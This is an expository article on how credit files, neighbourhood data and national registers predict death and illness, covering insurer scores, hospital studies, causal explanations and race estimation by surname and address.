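The credit bureau TransUnion dealt with the shortage of deaths by using a very large sample. Its files for 1998 covered about 90% of American adults. After dropping people under 20 or over 70, and those with no credit history or no valid Social Security number, it had 92 million records to match against the government's list of deaths. It trained a model on 44 million of them, tested it on 30 million, and gave the other 18 million to Reinsurance Group of America (RGA), a company that insures life insurers. The resulting credit-based mortality score, TrueRisk Life, was finished in 2014 and runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 100. When TransUnion designed it, about 1% of the population had each score. According to RGA, it uses 25 of the more than 800 facts TransUnion considered, including the age of the oldest account, recent applications for credit, debts in collection and how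 much of a credit limit the person uses. It does not use income or property records.

RGA shares in the fees that TransUnion collects for the score, so it has a financial interest in what its studies find. But the studies are very large, and RGA's main test used people whom TransUnion had kept out of the training data.

In that test, which ran from 1999 to 2010, the worst-scoring 5% had more than six times the mortality of the best-scoring 5%. Nobbe, Pickett and Prange (2022), in *TrueRisk® Life Population Study*, followed the same cohort to the end of 2020 and found a ratio of 4.48, based on about 2 million deaths among 11.6 million people. Some weakening is natural over 22 years, but credit records from 1998 still separated high death rates from low ones in the 2010s.

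The death data may account for part of the fall. Until late 2011 RGA could use a nearly complete Social Security file. After that it had to combine several less complete sources, and the ratio began to drop faster at the same time. RGA corrected for missing deaths by age and year, but not by score. For example, if its sources caught only 92% of deaths among people aged 50 to 55 in 2019, it multiplied the expected deaths for that group by 0.92. Nobbe and colleagues suspect that their sources missed more deaths among people with bad scores, which would make the true ratio higher than 4.48. That is plausible, but the explanation also suits RGA, and the data are not enough to test it.

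About 5% of the people scored in 2009 had thin files, and more than 80% of that group scored between 91 and 100. Within that top band, people with thin files seemed to die at a higher rate than the others, so TransUnion's model correctly ranked them as risky on average. RGA left out anyone whose file was too empty to score.

The bigger limit is that the 4.48 is adjusted only for age, sex and calendar year. People with bad scores may die sooner partly because more of them smoke or already have an illness, both of which an insurer would learn from an ordinary application. Munich Re, another reinsurer, had the same problem when it tested the Risk Classifier on a LexisNexis Risk Solutions sample of 8 million people who had shopped for car or home insurance. It did not know who smoked and assumed that 15% did. The score separated high death rates from low ones within low, medium and high bands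 of wealth, so it probably measures more than wealth, but Munich Re had wealth estimates for only 56% of the sample.

RGA did look at people who had already been through medical checks. Among non-smokers with fully underwritten policies of $100,000 or more, those with scores above 70 had about 2.6 times the mortality of those with scores below 10 in the same risk class. RGA estimates that underwriting roughly halves the score's power to separate people. The remaining difference is large, but two things might exaggerate it. First, people in the same risk class can have rather different test results, so credit might add less to a model that included those results. Second, people with the worst scores dropped their policies four to seven times as often in the early years as people with the best. If mostly healthy people left, since sick people have more reason to keep paying, the mortality of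 those who stayed would overstate the risk associated with a bad score.

### What a fourfold ratio says about one person

Among 100,000 people with the best scores, who die at a rate of 0.1% a year, 100 die in a year. Among 100,000 with the worst scores, who die at a rate of 0.45%, 450 die, or 4.5 times as many. In the first group 99,900 people survive the year, and in the second 99,550 do, which is more than 99%. Predicting death within the year for each person in the second group would be wrong about 221 times for every time it was right.

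Over a longer period, the ratio between the groups becomes a slightly better guide to what will happen to an individual. At the same yearly rates, 4.4% of the worst group and 1.0% of the best would die within ten years. Real rates rise with age, so both figures would be higher. Within these two groups, the AUC for distinguishing people who die in the first year from those who survive is only 0.66. Even that overstates how well the score predicts death across the population, because it leaves out the 90% of people in the middle.

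If an insurer has sold everyone a $500,000 policy, the 350 extra deaths cost it $175 million a year, or $1,750 for each member of the worst group. If it charged both groups the same price, it would lose money on the worst group and lose customers from the other. So the score can be worth a great deal to a company with 100,000 customers even though it predicts almost nothing about any one of them. Nobbe and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of people who scored 91 to 100 in 2008 were still in that band in 2012, so someone whom one insurer turns away will probably be turned away by the next one that uses the score.

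### Adding credit to a medical file

Wong-Stewart, Hu and Ma (2026), in *RGA Validation*, came closest to measuring what credit records add, because they could score the same applicants with and without those records. They tested Irix, a score from the actuarial firm Milliman that predicts death from a person's prescriptions and can also use diagnoses and credit records. Their June study covers 57.6 million people aged 18 to 85 who applied for life, health and other insurance between 2005 and 2024. Of these applicants, 3.1 million died.

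The best-scoring 30% of applicants are roughly the group to whom an insurer might offer its lowest prices. Among those aged 18 to 35, this group's relative mortality (study average = 100%) was 31% when the score used prescriptions and diagnoses, and 26% when it also used credit records. Credit records helped at every age, but most for this age group, probably because young adults have seen few doctors and so have short medical files.

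Suppose the average death rate at these ages is 1 in 1,000 a year. The death rate among the insurer's chosen 30% would then be 0.31 per 1,000 without credit records and 0.26 with them, a difference of five deaths a year for every 100,000 policies. On policies of $500,000, that is worth $25 per customer per year. This would be useful to an insurer, but the improvement is much smaller than the fourfold ratio.

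Better modelling of medical data can bring some of the same gain as adding credit data. With the same prescription and diagnosis data, relative mortality in the best 30% of all applicants was 32% under version 3.0 of the score and 29% under version 4.0. Versions that included credit improved less, so some of what credit had added was information that Milliman could have extracted from the medical data.

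Version 4.0 was also better calibrated, with predictions close to actual deaths across the range of risk. Version 3.0 had predicted too few deaths among the safest applicants and too many among the riskiest, so an insurer that set premiums directly from its predictions would have undercharged the first group and overcharged the second.

Milliman supplied the data and told RGA that it may have used some or all of the data to develop the scores. If so, the scores were tested at least partly on the same people used to develop them, and the gains for every version may be too high. The data also missed some deaths, and RGA assumed a shortfall of 14% in one illustration.

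### Evidence from health plans and hospitals

The health scores have much weaker support. In the EveryMove trial, LexisNexis Risk Solutions scored 5,000 members of a health plan, and EveryMove, a company that ran member-engagement programmes, checked the scores against claims. The highest-scoring tenth were sicker overall and had significantly higher risk than average for diabetes, cancer, heart disease and four other kinds of condition, while the lowest-scoring tenth had significantly lower risk for these conditions. Neither tenth differed from the average for pregnancy and metabolic conditions. The pattern was reversed for mental health and substance abuse, where the highest-scoring tenth had significantly lower risk than average and the lowest-scoring tenth had significantly higher risk.

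LexisNexis did not explain the reversal. One possibility is that claims record who gets treatment, and people with fewer resources see therapists less often. Whatever the reason, a plan that used the score to find members in need of mental health care would have called the wrong people. The announcement did not include an AUC or the size of any of the differences. It also did not compare the score with age alone, which matters because LexisNexis had everyone's date of birth, and age by itself would identify many of the members with cancer and heart disease.

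Jvion, a company that sells predictions to hospitals, published a fuller study, *Using Applied Machine Learning to Predict Healthcare Utilization Based on Socioeconomic Determinants* (Chen, Bergman and colleagues, 2020). It predicted which of 138,115 patients at three health systems in Ohio, Georgia and Alabama would go into hospital or visit an emergency department in the next 90 days. The model used age group, sex, race, census and environmental data for the patient's neighbourhood, and purchased indexes of shopping and other habits, but no medical inputs. Its AUC was 0.83 on the 30% of patients held back for testing. Flagging the riskiest 30% of patients caught 79% of those who went on to need hospital or emergency care. In every 1,000 patients, that means flagging 300 to find 37 of the 47 who needed such care.

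An AUC of 0.83 is high for a model that uses no diagnoses. But Chen and colleagues, all of them Jvion employees, did not report how well age, sex and race would have predicted alone, or whether their data improved on a medical file. Their most important predictor was air quality, with more than twice the weight of income. They had removed ZIP codes and states from the model so that regional differences in hospital use would not affect it. Air quality could easily have reintroduced those differences, since a model needs little more than a pollution reading to tell only three places apart. Testing on a fourth health system would expose this problem, but a random split would not, because all three places appear in both the training and test data.

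Bhavsar and colleagues at Duke University ran the comparison that Jvion left out. They gave a model 41 items from the medical records of patients in Durham County, North Carolina, then added a deprivation index for each patient's census tract, and tested both versions on 122,812 patients. The table shows how well each version predicted events over the following three years, measured by a version of the AUC for events that happen at different times.

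| Event | Neighbourhood index alone | Medical record alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.525 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Stroke | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Asthma admission | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Accident admission | 0.606 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Emergency visit | 0.629 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Any hospital admission | 0.532 | 0.740 | 0.742 |

Patients in poorer neighbourhoods went into hospital sooner for every cause, but the neighbourhood index added almost nothing to the predictions (at most 0.008). Part of the reason is that the medical record already contained much of the same information. Age, sex, race and type of insurance together explained 28.7% of the variation in the index. A neighbourhood measure might therefore add more for an insurer that cannot use race than it did at Duke, but this should worry the insurer, because the measure would be partly standing in for race.

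A much larger study had a similar result. *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models* (Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues, 2020) used data on 2.95 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that runs its own hospitals in California. It added 27 neighbourhood measures, from crime to food shops, to age, sex and diagnoses, and tested three kinds of model on seven outcomes over one year. The AUC for death was 0.94 with or without the neighbourhood data. For high cost, it was 0.85 without the data and 0.84 with it.

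In the 2020 study of risk adjustment among privately insured adults, adding ZIP code measures did not improve overall accuracy. The best model explained 38.8% of the variation in next year's costs without them and 38.7% with them. But the model without them underestimated costs in areas with high poverty, high inequality or many uninsured people. Adding the measures narrowed the gap there by about 3%, or some $200 per person per year. The margins of error for the two versions overlapped, so the $200 is uncertain. If it is real, payments based on the model without the measures would be too low for plans with many members in such areas, even though its overall accuracy is about the same. The builder should check calibration separately for poor areas even when the AUC does not change.

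### Why the results differ

Adding credit records to medical records seems to improve predictions of illness and death somewhat, while adding neighbourhood data improves them hardly at all. One likely reason is that a credit file describes one person, while a deprivation score describes a whole census tract, and Durham County has only 73 tracts.

Credit scores predict death over one or two decades, while the hospital studies cover at most three years. Schuler and colleagues think neighbourhood data might help more over longer periods, because poverty damages health slowly, whereas a recent diagnosis is a strong predictor of health over the next year. Bhavsar and colleagues found no sign of this in predictions from 30 days to three years ahead, but that is a short period for testing a slow effect.

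The statistics are also hard to compare. A ratio between the best and worst 5% compares only the extremes, where a score works best. An AUC covers everyone, and in a group aged from 18 to over 80 it mostly measures age, because a model that ranks the old above the young will predict death well. Kaiser's AUC of 0.94 leaves little room for any new record to show an effect. Calculating the gain within age bands, as RGA did for Irix, gives a fairer comparison. Had Bhavsar or Schuler reported relative mortality in the best 30% of young adults, they might have found a small gain. An AUC for Irix across all ages might hardly have changed when Milliman added credit.

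The records are more useful when less is known about a person's health. They add very little for a patient with years of tests and diagnoses. EveryMove's customers had new members with no claims, and the records could be quite useful for them. None of these studies measured how much better the records predict than age and sex do for such people, although a health plan could easily do so by scoring new members on the day they join and checking the predictions a year later.

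### National registers and language models

Denmark's records are far better than any American company's, so they can help show how far prediction could go. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) built a model called life2vec from the country's registers for 2008 to 2015. They turned each salary payment, job, move and hospital diagnosis into a kind of sentence, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on these sequences. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a measure of agreement between predictions and deaths, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was about 11% better than the next best model.

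Its balanced accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 55.5% for life tables. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a model predicts correctly, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would score 50%. The 78.8% does not mean that 79% of the people predicted to die actually died.

The paper's supplement has a result that bears more directly on added value. Trained on work and income records alone, life2vec reached 76.4%, and adding health records raised this by only 2.4 points. This does not show that money predicts death almost as well as medicine does. Savcisens and colleagues did not report a model trained on health records alone, so the gain from adding work and income records to health records is unknown. The Danish work records also include sick leave, which raised the predicted chance of death in one worked example, so a good part of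 the work and income data was medical.

Even with these records, life2vec failed to predict many deaths. In the 2023 preprint, the deaths it had rated among the least likely included two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack. Savcisens and colleagues state that the model is for research, not for judging individuals.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took a language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. When a person's next recorded event was death, the model predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the next best method. When it missed a death, it usually predicted a new diagnosis instead, which is a sensible mistake. The task is easier than an insurer's in one way, because the model only has to predict the next event, while an insurer has to predict whether someone will die by a given date.

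The Dutch contest on births is less encouraging for complicated models. Teams had records on the whole population, and Sivak and colleagues compared their models by F1, a score that is high only if a model finds most of the people who have the outcome and raises few false alarms. A life2vec-style model and a language model both scored 0.57, while an ordinary model made of decision trees scored 0.59. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people improved scores only marginally. Chance in conception and pregnancy makes perfect prediction impossible, but Sivak and colleagues estimate that the highest possible score is at least 0.88, so chance explains only part of the shortfall.

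Models trained on separate survey answers from fewer than 1,000 people predicted births better than models trained on register data for 4 million. The best survey model also made smaller errors than the best register model when both predicted births for the same people. The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when Sivak and colleagues removed that question, the other questions could not make up for it. A life insurer's question about smoking is similarly hard to replace.

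## Finding out why the records predict illness

Accuracy tests do not show why a record predicts illness. Four people can have the same unpaid card balance in their credit files for different reasons. A cashier lost her job, stopped buying her blood pressure tablets and had a stroke. A roofer had a stroke, could not work and stopped paying his card. A man who left school at 15 and smokes forty cigarettes a day has never kept track of his bills or his health. A healthy care worker fell behind because no bank would lend to her and she had to borrow elsewhere at a ruinous interest rate.

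Hardship damaged the cashier's health, while the roofer got into financial trouble because of illness. Something in the smoker's early life caused both his debts and his bad lungs. The care worker's record is the result of unequal treatment, if banks refused her for reasons other than how likely she was to repay. A model given only the unpaid balance gives all four the same score, but what an insurer or hospital should do with that score depends on which of these explanations is most common.

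### How to tell the explanations apart

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If a person's debts appeared years before their first symptoms, the symptoms probably did not cause the debts. A control is a comparison among people who are alike in some other respect. If poor credit predicts heart disease in general but not among people with the same schooling, schooling or something associated with it probably explains the link. A natural experiment is an event, such as a lottery or an earthquake, that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their health or habits.

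| Explanation | What comes first | What a control should show | A useful natural experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship damages health | The debt, eviction or lost job | The link survives adjustment for earlier health | A lottery that relieves hardship |
| Illness damages finances | The illness, perhaps undiagnosed | The link shrinks after adjustment for health when the debt arose | A sudden illness or accident |
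| Common cause | The cause, often in childhood | The link shrinks after adjustment for the cause | A school programme that changes the cause |
| Unequal treatment | The refused loan or lower wage | The link shrinks among people whom lenders and employers treated alike | A change in lending or housing law |

Each test can mislead. Many diseases begin long before they are diagnosed, so a debt that precedes the diagnosis may still result from the disease. Controls can also remove a real effect. If hardship harms people by raising their blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure will hide that harm.

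The long follow-up of TrueRisk Life allows a rough test of whether illness had already damaged people's finances when they were scored in 1998. Many people in that position would have died within a few years, yet the 1998 scores still predicted deaths in the 2010s, so existing illness cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because the scores became less predictive over time, as expected if some of the early deaths were among people who were already ill. Gaps in the death records could also explain that decline.

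### Hardship that damages health

People who are short of money put off treatment, live in worse housing and suffer more stress. A bad credit file can add to the hardship it records. *Does Consumer Credit Precede or Follow Health Among Older Adults?* (Dean, Chung and colleagues, 2024) notes that about half of American employers use credit histories in hiring, so a poor file can keep someone from getting a job and the health insurance that comes with it. It can also affect where a person can rent.

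Moving to Opportunity provides good evidence that poor surroundings cause illness, because a lottery decided which families were offered housing vouchers, and years later the women who received an offer had less diabetes than those who did not. Relieving debt has had less success. Between 2018 and 2020, the economists Raymond Kluender, Neale Mahoney and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with a charity that cancelled medical debts with a face value of $169 million for 83,401 people. On average, neither their mental health nor their access to credit improved compared with people whose debts were not cancelled. The relief may have come too late, after the worst of the strain. Unpaid bills may also be mostly a sign of a wider lack of money, which cancelling the bills would not fix.

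If a record predicts illness because hardship caused the illness, an insurer that uses the record to set premiums charges people more for being poor. The insurer may be estimating the risk correctly, but the higher premium leaves its customers with even less money for medicine and rent. A hospital can use the same record to address the hardship, by offering patients a lift to the clinic or help with a housing application.

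### Illness that damages finances

The best evidence on how illness damages finances comes from hospital admissions. *The Economic Consequences of Hospital Admissions* (Dobkin, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2018) linked Californian hospital records from 2003 to 2007 to patients' credit reports from 2002 to 2011. The main group was 400,000 insured adults aged 25 to 64. The study compared their finances before and after admission, allowing for existing trends. A sudden change in finances at admission is hard to explain by upbringing or thrift, because neither changes in that month.

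Four years later, a hospital admission had added about $300 to insured patients' unpaid bills and about $6,000 to uninsured patients' bills. In both groups, credit limits fell by about 5% and borrowing by about 10%. The chance of bankruptcy rose by 0.4 percentage points for the insured and 1.4 points for the uninsured, but did not rise among people over 65. Earlier researchers had blamed medical events for 20% to 60% of bankruptcies. Dobkin and colleagues attribute about 4% of bankruptcies among insured adults under 65 to hospital admissions, and about 6% among uninsured ones. Their figures do not cover illnesses that people manage without a hospital stay.

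For insured patients, lost pay did more financial damage than medical bills. In a separate national survey, insured people who were hospitalized in their fifties paid an average of $1,429 a year more for care over the next three years and earned $8,753 a year less. By the third year, they were paying $1,011 more and earning $11,071 less. Social insurance replaced only about a tenth of the lost earnings. Removing medical bills from a credit file therefore leaves much of the evidence of illness, such as missed car loan and card payments that a sick person could no longer afford.

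Dementia can damage a person's finances before it is diagnosed. *The Financial Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, 2020) linked Medicare claims to 20 years of credit records for more than 80,000 older Americans living alone. People who later received a dementia diagnosis missed more payments up to six years beforehand, and there was no similar pattern before a range of other illnesses. The gap six years before diagnosis was small. Physician's Weekly reports that 7.7% of the people who later received a diagnosis missed payments, compared with 7.3% of the others.

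In a much larger study, *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) matched credit and Medicare records by Social Security number for 2.4 million people, of whom 477,324 received a dementia diagnosis between 2000 and 2017. Late payments were more common in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. Trouble with credit cards came early, and trouble with mortgages began about three years before diagnosis. Gresenz and colleagues repeated the analysis for cancer, hip fracture and arthritis, and the results supported memory loss, rather than illness in general, as the cause of the late payments. For people living alone, the estimated effects before diagnosis were two to three times as large as Nicholas's. Gresenz and colleagues suggest that Nicholas introduced errors by matching people on household characteristics instead of a unique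 identifier.

Late payments are still a poor way to detect dementia. One year before diagnosis, the chance of a late payment was 1.5 percentage points above a baseline of about 7.7%. Among 1,000 people aged 75 to 84, about 28 will be diagnosed within a year. At these rates, two or three of the 28 are behind on a payment, along with about 75 of the other 972. Someone with a late payment therefore has about a 3.3% chance of a diagnosis in the coming year, compared with 2.8% for the whole group. A bank that offered help with bills to all 77 or so people with late payments would do little harm, but an insurer that treated them as likely dementia patients would be wrong about nearly all of them.

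The effects were larger for Black people than for white people. Gresenz and colleagues think this is partly because Black patients tend to be diagnosed later, which gives the disease more time to damage their credit before family or doctors step in.

### Whether credit or health changes first

Dean and colleagues tested both directions in one group of people from ACTIVE, a trial of memory and reasoning exercises for healthy people aged 65 and over. They obtained TransUnion credit records from 2001 to 2017 for 1,740 of the trial's 2,802 participants. Participants rated their own health on a standard questionnaire, and up to 13% were in poor health in any year.

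Poor credit preceded poor health. Each extra 50 points of credit score was associated with 13% lower odds of poor health three years later, but the one- and two-year results were too uncertain to rule out chance. A serious default, meaning an account unpaid for about four to six months or more, was associated with 86% higher odds of poor health three years later (plausible range 24% to 179%). Credit scores also fell after poor health began, by about 4 points in the first year and 8 points by the third, on a scale from 501 to 990. The difference had disappeared by the fourth year. New defaults did not consistently follow poor health, perhaps because nearly everyone of the participants' age has Medicare.

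Credit scores began to fall about four years before people reported poor health, but this is weaker evidence that financial hardship causes illness than it appears. People may already have been ill without knowing it during those years, as the dementia studies show. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, people with new unpaid collections had more than twice the odds of mild cognitive impairment within three years. Only five of the 15 estimates of how credit predicts overall health were statistically significant. Nearly a third of the trial's participants had no matching credit record, often because of address problems, so the sample probably leaves out people with unstable housing.

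Dean and colleagues suggest using a default as a reason to check on an older person's health. This makes sense for a doctor, but pricing insurance on such a record is hard to defend. If the record predicts illness because illness caused it, it is effectively health data. Someone who agrees to a credit check may reveal a disease that they don't know they have. An applicant who does know may pay for it twice. If an insurer raises the premium for a declared stroke and then adds a separate surcharge for poor credit, the late payments that followed the stroke raise the price again. Fitting both kinds of data in one model reduces this double counting.

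### Medical debt on credit reports

Medical debt is the clearest sign of illness in a credit file, but credit bureaus now remove much of it. In 2022 the three national bureaus agreed to leave out paid medical debts and those less than a year overdue, and since spring 2023 they have also left out those under $500. About 15 million people still have medical debt on their reports, according to a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group (NCLC 2025, updated September 2026). Experts in PBS News' *Millions of Americans have medical debt* (2026) describe medical debt as a growing risk even for people with health insurance.

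No federal ban on medical debt in credit reports is in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued one in January 2025, but a Texas court struck it down that July after the Bureau, under new leadership, and the credit industry both asked it to. The rule covered only reports to lenders making credit decisions, so a credit bureau could still have included medical debt in a report to a life insurer. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia now have their own limits, but courts disagree about whether federal law allows them. A federal appeals court upheld Maine's earlier restrictions in 2022, while a Texas district court ruled against a Texas law on surprise medical bills in August 2026.

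These changes cause two problems for anyone scoring health from credit files. First, TransUnion developed TrueRisk Life on files from 1998, long before the bureaus adopted their limits, so a count of debts in collection may mean something different today. If the 1998 count included small medical bills, the model now rates a person with the same illness and the same bills as safer than it would have then. Second, many states with restrictions have little or no medical debt on credit reports, so an unpaid $3,000 hospital bill may lower a score in one state and not appear on the report in another. A model builder can avoid both problems by removing medical debts from the training data and from the files of the people being scored.

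### The Dunedin study and common causes

Israel, Caspi and colleagues (2014), in *Credit scores, cardiovascular disease risk, and human capital*, tested whether the same childhood and adult traits explain both bad credit and bad health. They used data from a study that has followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. At 38, the participants took medical tests, and the researchers obtained their credit scores from a credit bureau. They also estimated each person's "heart age" from cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. Heart ages ranged from 22 to 85.

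People with 100 more credit points had a heart age 13 months younger on average. After adjustment for sex, the correlation between credit score and heart age was −0.247, which means that one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Israel and colleagues then adjusted for possible causes and measured how much of the correlation remained:

share explained = 1 − (correlation after adjustment ÷ original correlation)

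| Adjustment | Correlation left | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Recent illness, unemployment or earthquake | −0.232 | 6% |
| Household income at 38 | −0.209 | 15% |
| Childhood self-control, IQ and parents' occupation | −0.192 | 22% |
| Adult self-control, IQ and education | −0.136 | 45% |

The shares overlap, because people with more education also earn more, so they do not add up to a total.

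A factor explains much of the link only if it affects both credit and health. Its contribution is roughly its correlation with one multiplied by its correlation with the other. Recent misfortunes had a correlation of −0.25 with credit scores but only 0.08 with heart age. The product is −0.02, a small part of the −0.247 correlation between credit scores and heart age. Recent misfortunes therefore accounted for only 6% of the link, even though the 222 people who had them averaged credit scores 97 points lower and heart ages 19 months older.

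Israel and colleagues conclude that credit scores predict heart disease because they capture a person's long history of "human capital", their term for education, cognitive ability and self-control. They emphasize childhood self-control because early teaching might improve it. The results support a common cause of poor credit and heart disease, but they are weaker evidence that self-control is the main one. Childhood self-control had a correlation of −0.18 with adult heart age, almost the same as childhood IQ (−0.19) and parents' occupation (−0.17), which measures the family's circumstances rather than the child's behavior. A child's impulsiveness may depend partly on a crowded home or a bad school, and Israel and colleagues make no assumption about the origins of self-control.

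The adult measure of self-control may also be biased. People who knew the participants rated how organised and persistent they were, and someone who knows that a friend smokes and owes money may well rate that friend as less organised. Self-control is also hard to measure consistently. The Dutch study *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other* found that several measures of it agreed only moderately or very weakly, although some did predict heart risk.

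The evidence against income as an explanation is also weaker than it seems. Income explained 15% of the link, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Childhood factors explained 22%, which was barely significant (p = 0.046). These results are too close to show that childhood factors matter and income does not.

Recent illness may have explained so little of the link in Dunedin because New Zealand has a public health system, and a hospital stay does not bring the bills it can in the United States. An American study might find that illness explains more of the link and personal traits explain less. In Dunedin, more than half of the link remained after adjustment for all three adult traits.

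Childhood conditions seem to affect later heart disease elsewhere. In Chile, *Childhood Socioeconomic Position and Cardiovascular Disease Among Older Women and Men* found more heart disease among older people who had grown up poor, especially men. *Assessment of a Comprehensive Early Childhood Education Program and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (Reynolds, Ou and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that the effect can be changed. It followed 1,060 Black and Hispanic children from very poor areas to the age of 37. Those who had attended a preschool programme had 20% lower estimated heart risk than similar children who had not, and extra years of schooling explained 23% of the difference. The researchers matched the groups instead of assigning children at random, so the parents who enrolled their children may have differed from other parents in ways that also lowered the children's risk.

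If credit scores and illness share a common cause, an insurer that checks an applicant's credit score indirectly learns about their education, intelligence and personality, as Israel and colleagues point out. Few applicants would expect this from a credit check, and none chose their parents' jobs. Insurers can often measure the risk more directly. If poor schooling harms the heart mainly through smoking and high blood pressure, an insurer can ask about smoking and measure blood pressure. An applicant from a poor family who does not smoke then pays a non-smoker's price.

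### Records that unequal treatment leaves

Americans with the same health and habits can have different financial records because of how lenders, employers and landlords treated them or their parents. From the 1930s, federal agencies insured mortgages mainly for white buyers and refused to insure many in Black neighbourhoods, until Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968. Families who could not buy a house in those years had none to borrow against or leave to their children.

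Gaps in homeownership, income and wealth remain large. In 2024, according to Census Bureau figures, about 74% of white households owned their homes, compared with about 49% of Hispanic and 46% of Black households. Nearly four in five households with incomes above the median owned their homes, compared with just over half of those below it. Median household income that year was about $92,500 for white households and about $56,000 for Black households. The difference in wealth is far greater. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey put median wealth at $285,000 for white households, $61,600 for Hispanic households and $44,900 for Black households. These figures show that the records are unequal before any model uses them, but not how much of each gap comes from discrimination today and how much from the past.

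Each gap affects the records differently. A family without savings may miss a card payment after a car repair that a family with the same wages and some savings could cover. Tenants tend to have more past addresses than owners. Segregation also affects area-level measures, because a Black family on a good income may live in a poorer neighbourhood than a white family on the same income. A model that uses ZIP codes or census tracts then attributes the neighbourhood's poverty to the Black family.

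Credit scores also introduce errors. Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024) compared a widely used credit score with a machine learning model trained on the same kind of information, using credit files on a million American households from 2004 to 2015. Both predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The credit score's AUC was about 0.85 and the model's was about 0.91. The credit score put 41% of people in a risk band that did not match how likely they were to default, and it performed worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Of the people it labelled subprime, 22% had a default risk typical of the next band up.

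Short credit histories explain part of this. The length of a person's credit history accounts for about 15% of the variation in the conventional credit score but only 8% in Albanesi and Vamossy's model, which also gave less weight to new credit and to the mix of loans. People whom banks have turned away have short histories and apply for credit more often, so the conventional score marks them down for things that do little to predict whether they will repay. Albanesi and Vamossy's model ranked young and low-income borrowers more favourably, and in most cases minority borrowers too. The files did not record race, so the comparison for minority borrowers relies on less direct information, such as where people live. Albanesi and Vamossy also cite a federal estimate that 11% of consumers had no score in 2010, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since lowered.

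Two of TrueRisk Life's inputs, the age of the oldest account and recent applications for credit, also depend on whether a person was able to borrow. They may still help to predict death, so dropping them could make the score less accurate. The death rate does not show whether lenders' past refusals caused the short credit histories.

A record can predict illness even when what it records has no effect on health. Suppose a health plan has 1,000 white members, of whom 740 own their homes, and 1,000 Black members, of whom 460 do. In a year, 10% of the white members fall seriously ill, compared with 15% of the Black members, because the hospitals near the Black members are worse. Within each group, owners and tenants fall ill at the same rate. Then 143 of the 1,200 owners fall ill (11.9%), and 107 of the 800 tenants do (13.4%). A model that doesn't use race will rate tenants as riskier, although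 renting doesn't make anyone ill. It overstates the risk of white tenants and understates that of Black owners. Because more Black members rent, it also predicts a higher average risk for Black members than for white members.

Using such a record carries past discrimination into the score. A health plan that used the score to decide where to send nurses would reach somewhat more Black members, who in this example are sicker, while a life insurer would charge more of them the higher price for tenants. Home ownership predicts illness here only because it is linked to race. The builder can find this out only by comparing owners and tenants within each racial group, and many insurers don't know their members' race.

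## Learning which group people belong to when it is not recorded

To compare owners with tenants among its Black members, a health plan has to know which members are Black, even if its model leaves out race. Companies usually know a customer's age and sex but not their race. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, car and home insurers typically collect no protected trait except gender. Lenders outside the mortgage market are generally not allowed to ask about race, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), and credit files do not include it. Health insurers have some data on race, but *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity* (Baeder, Baird and colleagues, 2024) describes it as often incomplete and inconsistent.

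### Asking, linking or estimating

Asking people is the most direct method, and federal guidelines prefer it, but answers can be hard to get. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a study of a large Massachusetts health plan, only 19% of members had reported their race to the plan, so the researchers estimated it for the other 81%. Covered California, the state's insurance marketplace, requires plans to obtain answers from 80% of members and ties a performance guarantee to that target. The racial makeup of people who decline to answer also differs from that of people who answer, so an audit limited to those who answered could give the wrong result for everyone else.

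Linking means matching customers to another source in which they have already reported their race. Researchers have matched bank records to voter files, which include race in six southern states, and credit scores to mortgage applications. Mortgage applications are a poor source for testing housing records, because they leave out people who have never tried to buy a home. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* matched 5.86 million patients, nearly 94% of those it tried to match, to Census Bureau records, but the two sources gave a different race or ethnicity for 8% of the matched patients. Part of the disagreement may come from clinic forms that offered no Hispanic category or allowed only one race.

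Estimating race requires only a name and an address, so the customer doesn't need to cooperate. It is the easiest method to apply to millions of old records, but it is also the least accurate.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed for studies of health care. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, taken from census lists. It then adjusts those shares for where the person lives, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

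P(race, given surname and place) = P(race, given surname) × P(place, given race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

P(place, given race) is the share of all people of that race who live in that place.

Suppose a state has 800,000 white residents, 200,000 Black residents and nobody else. Of its 4,000 residents called Carter, 2,400 are white and 1,600 are Black, so the surname alone gives a Carter a 40% chance of being Black. Eastside, a census tract, has 1,000 white and 3,000 Black residents, which is 1 in 800 of the state's white residents and 12 in 800 of its Black residents. If Carters are spread across the state like everyone else of their race, Eastside has 3 white Carters (2,400 ÷ 800) and 24 Black ones (1,600 × 12 ÷ 800). A Carter in Eastside therefore has a 24 in 27 chance of being Black, or 89%.

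Hillside, a richer tract, has 4,000 white and 250 Black residents. The same steps give 12 white Carters and 2 Black Carters, so a Carter in Hillside has a 14% chance of being Black.

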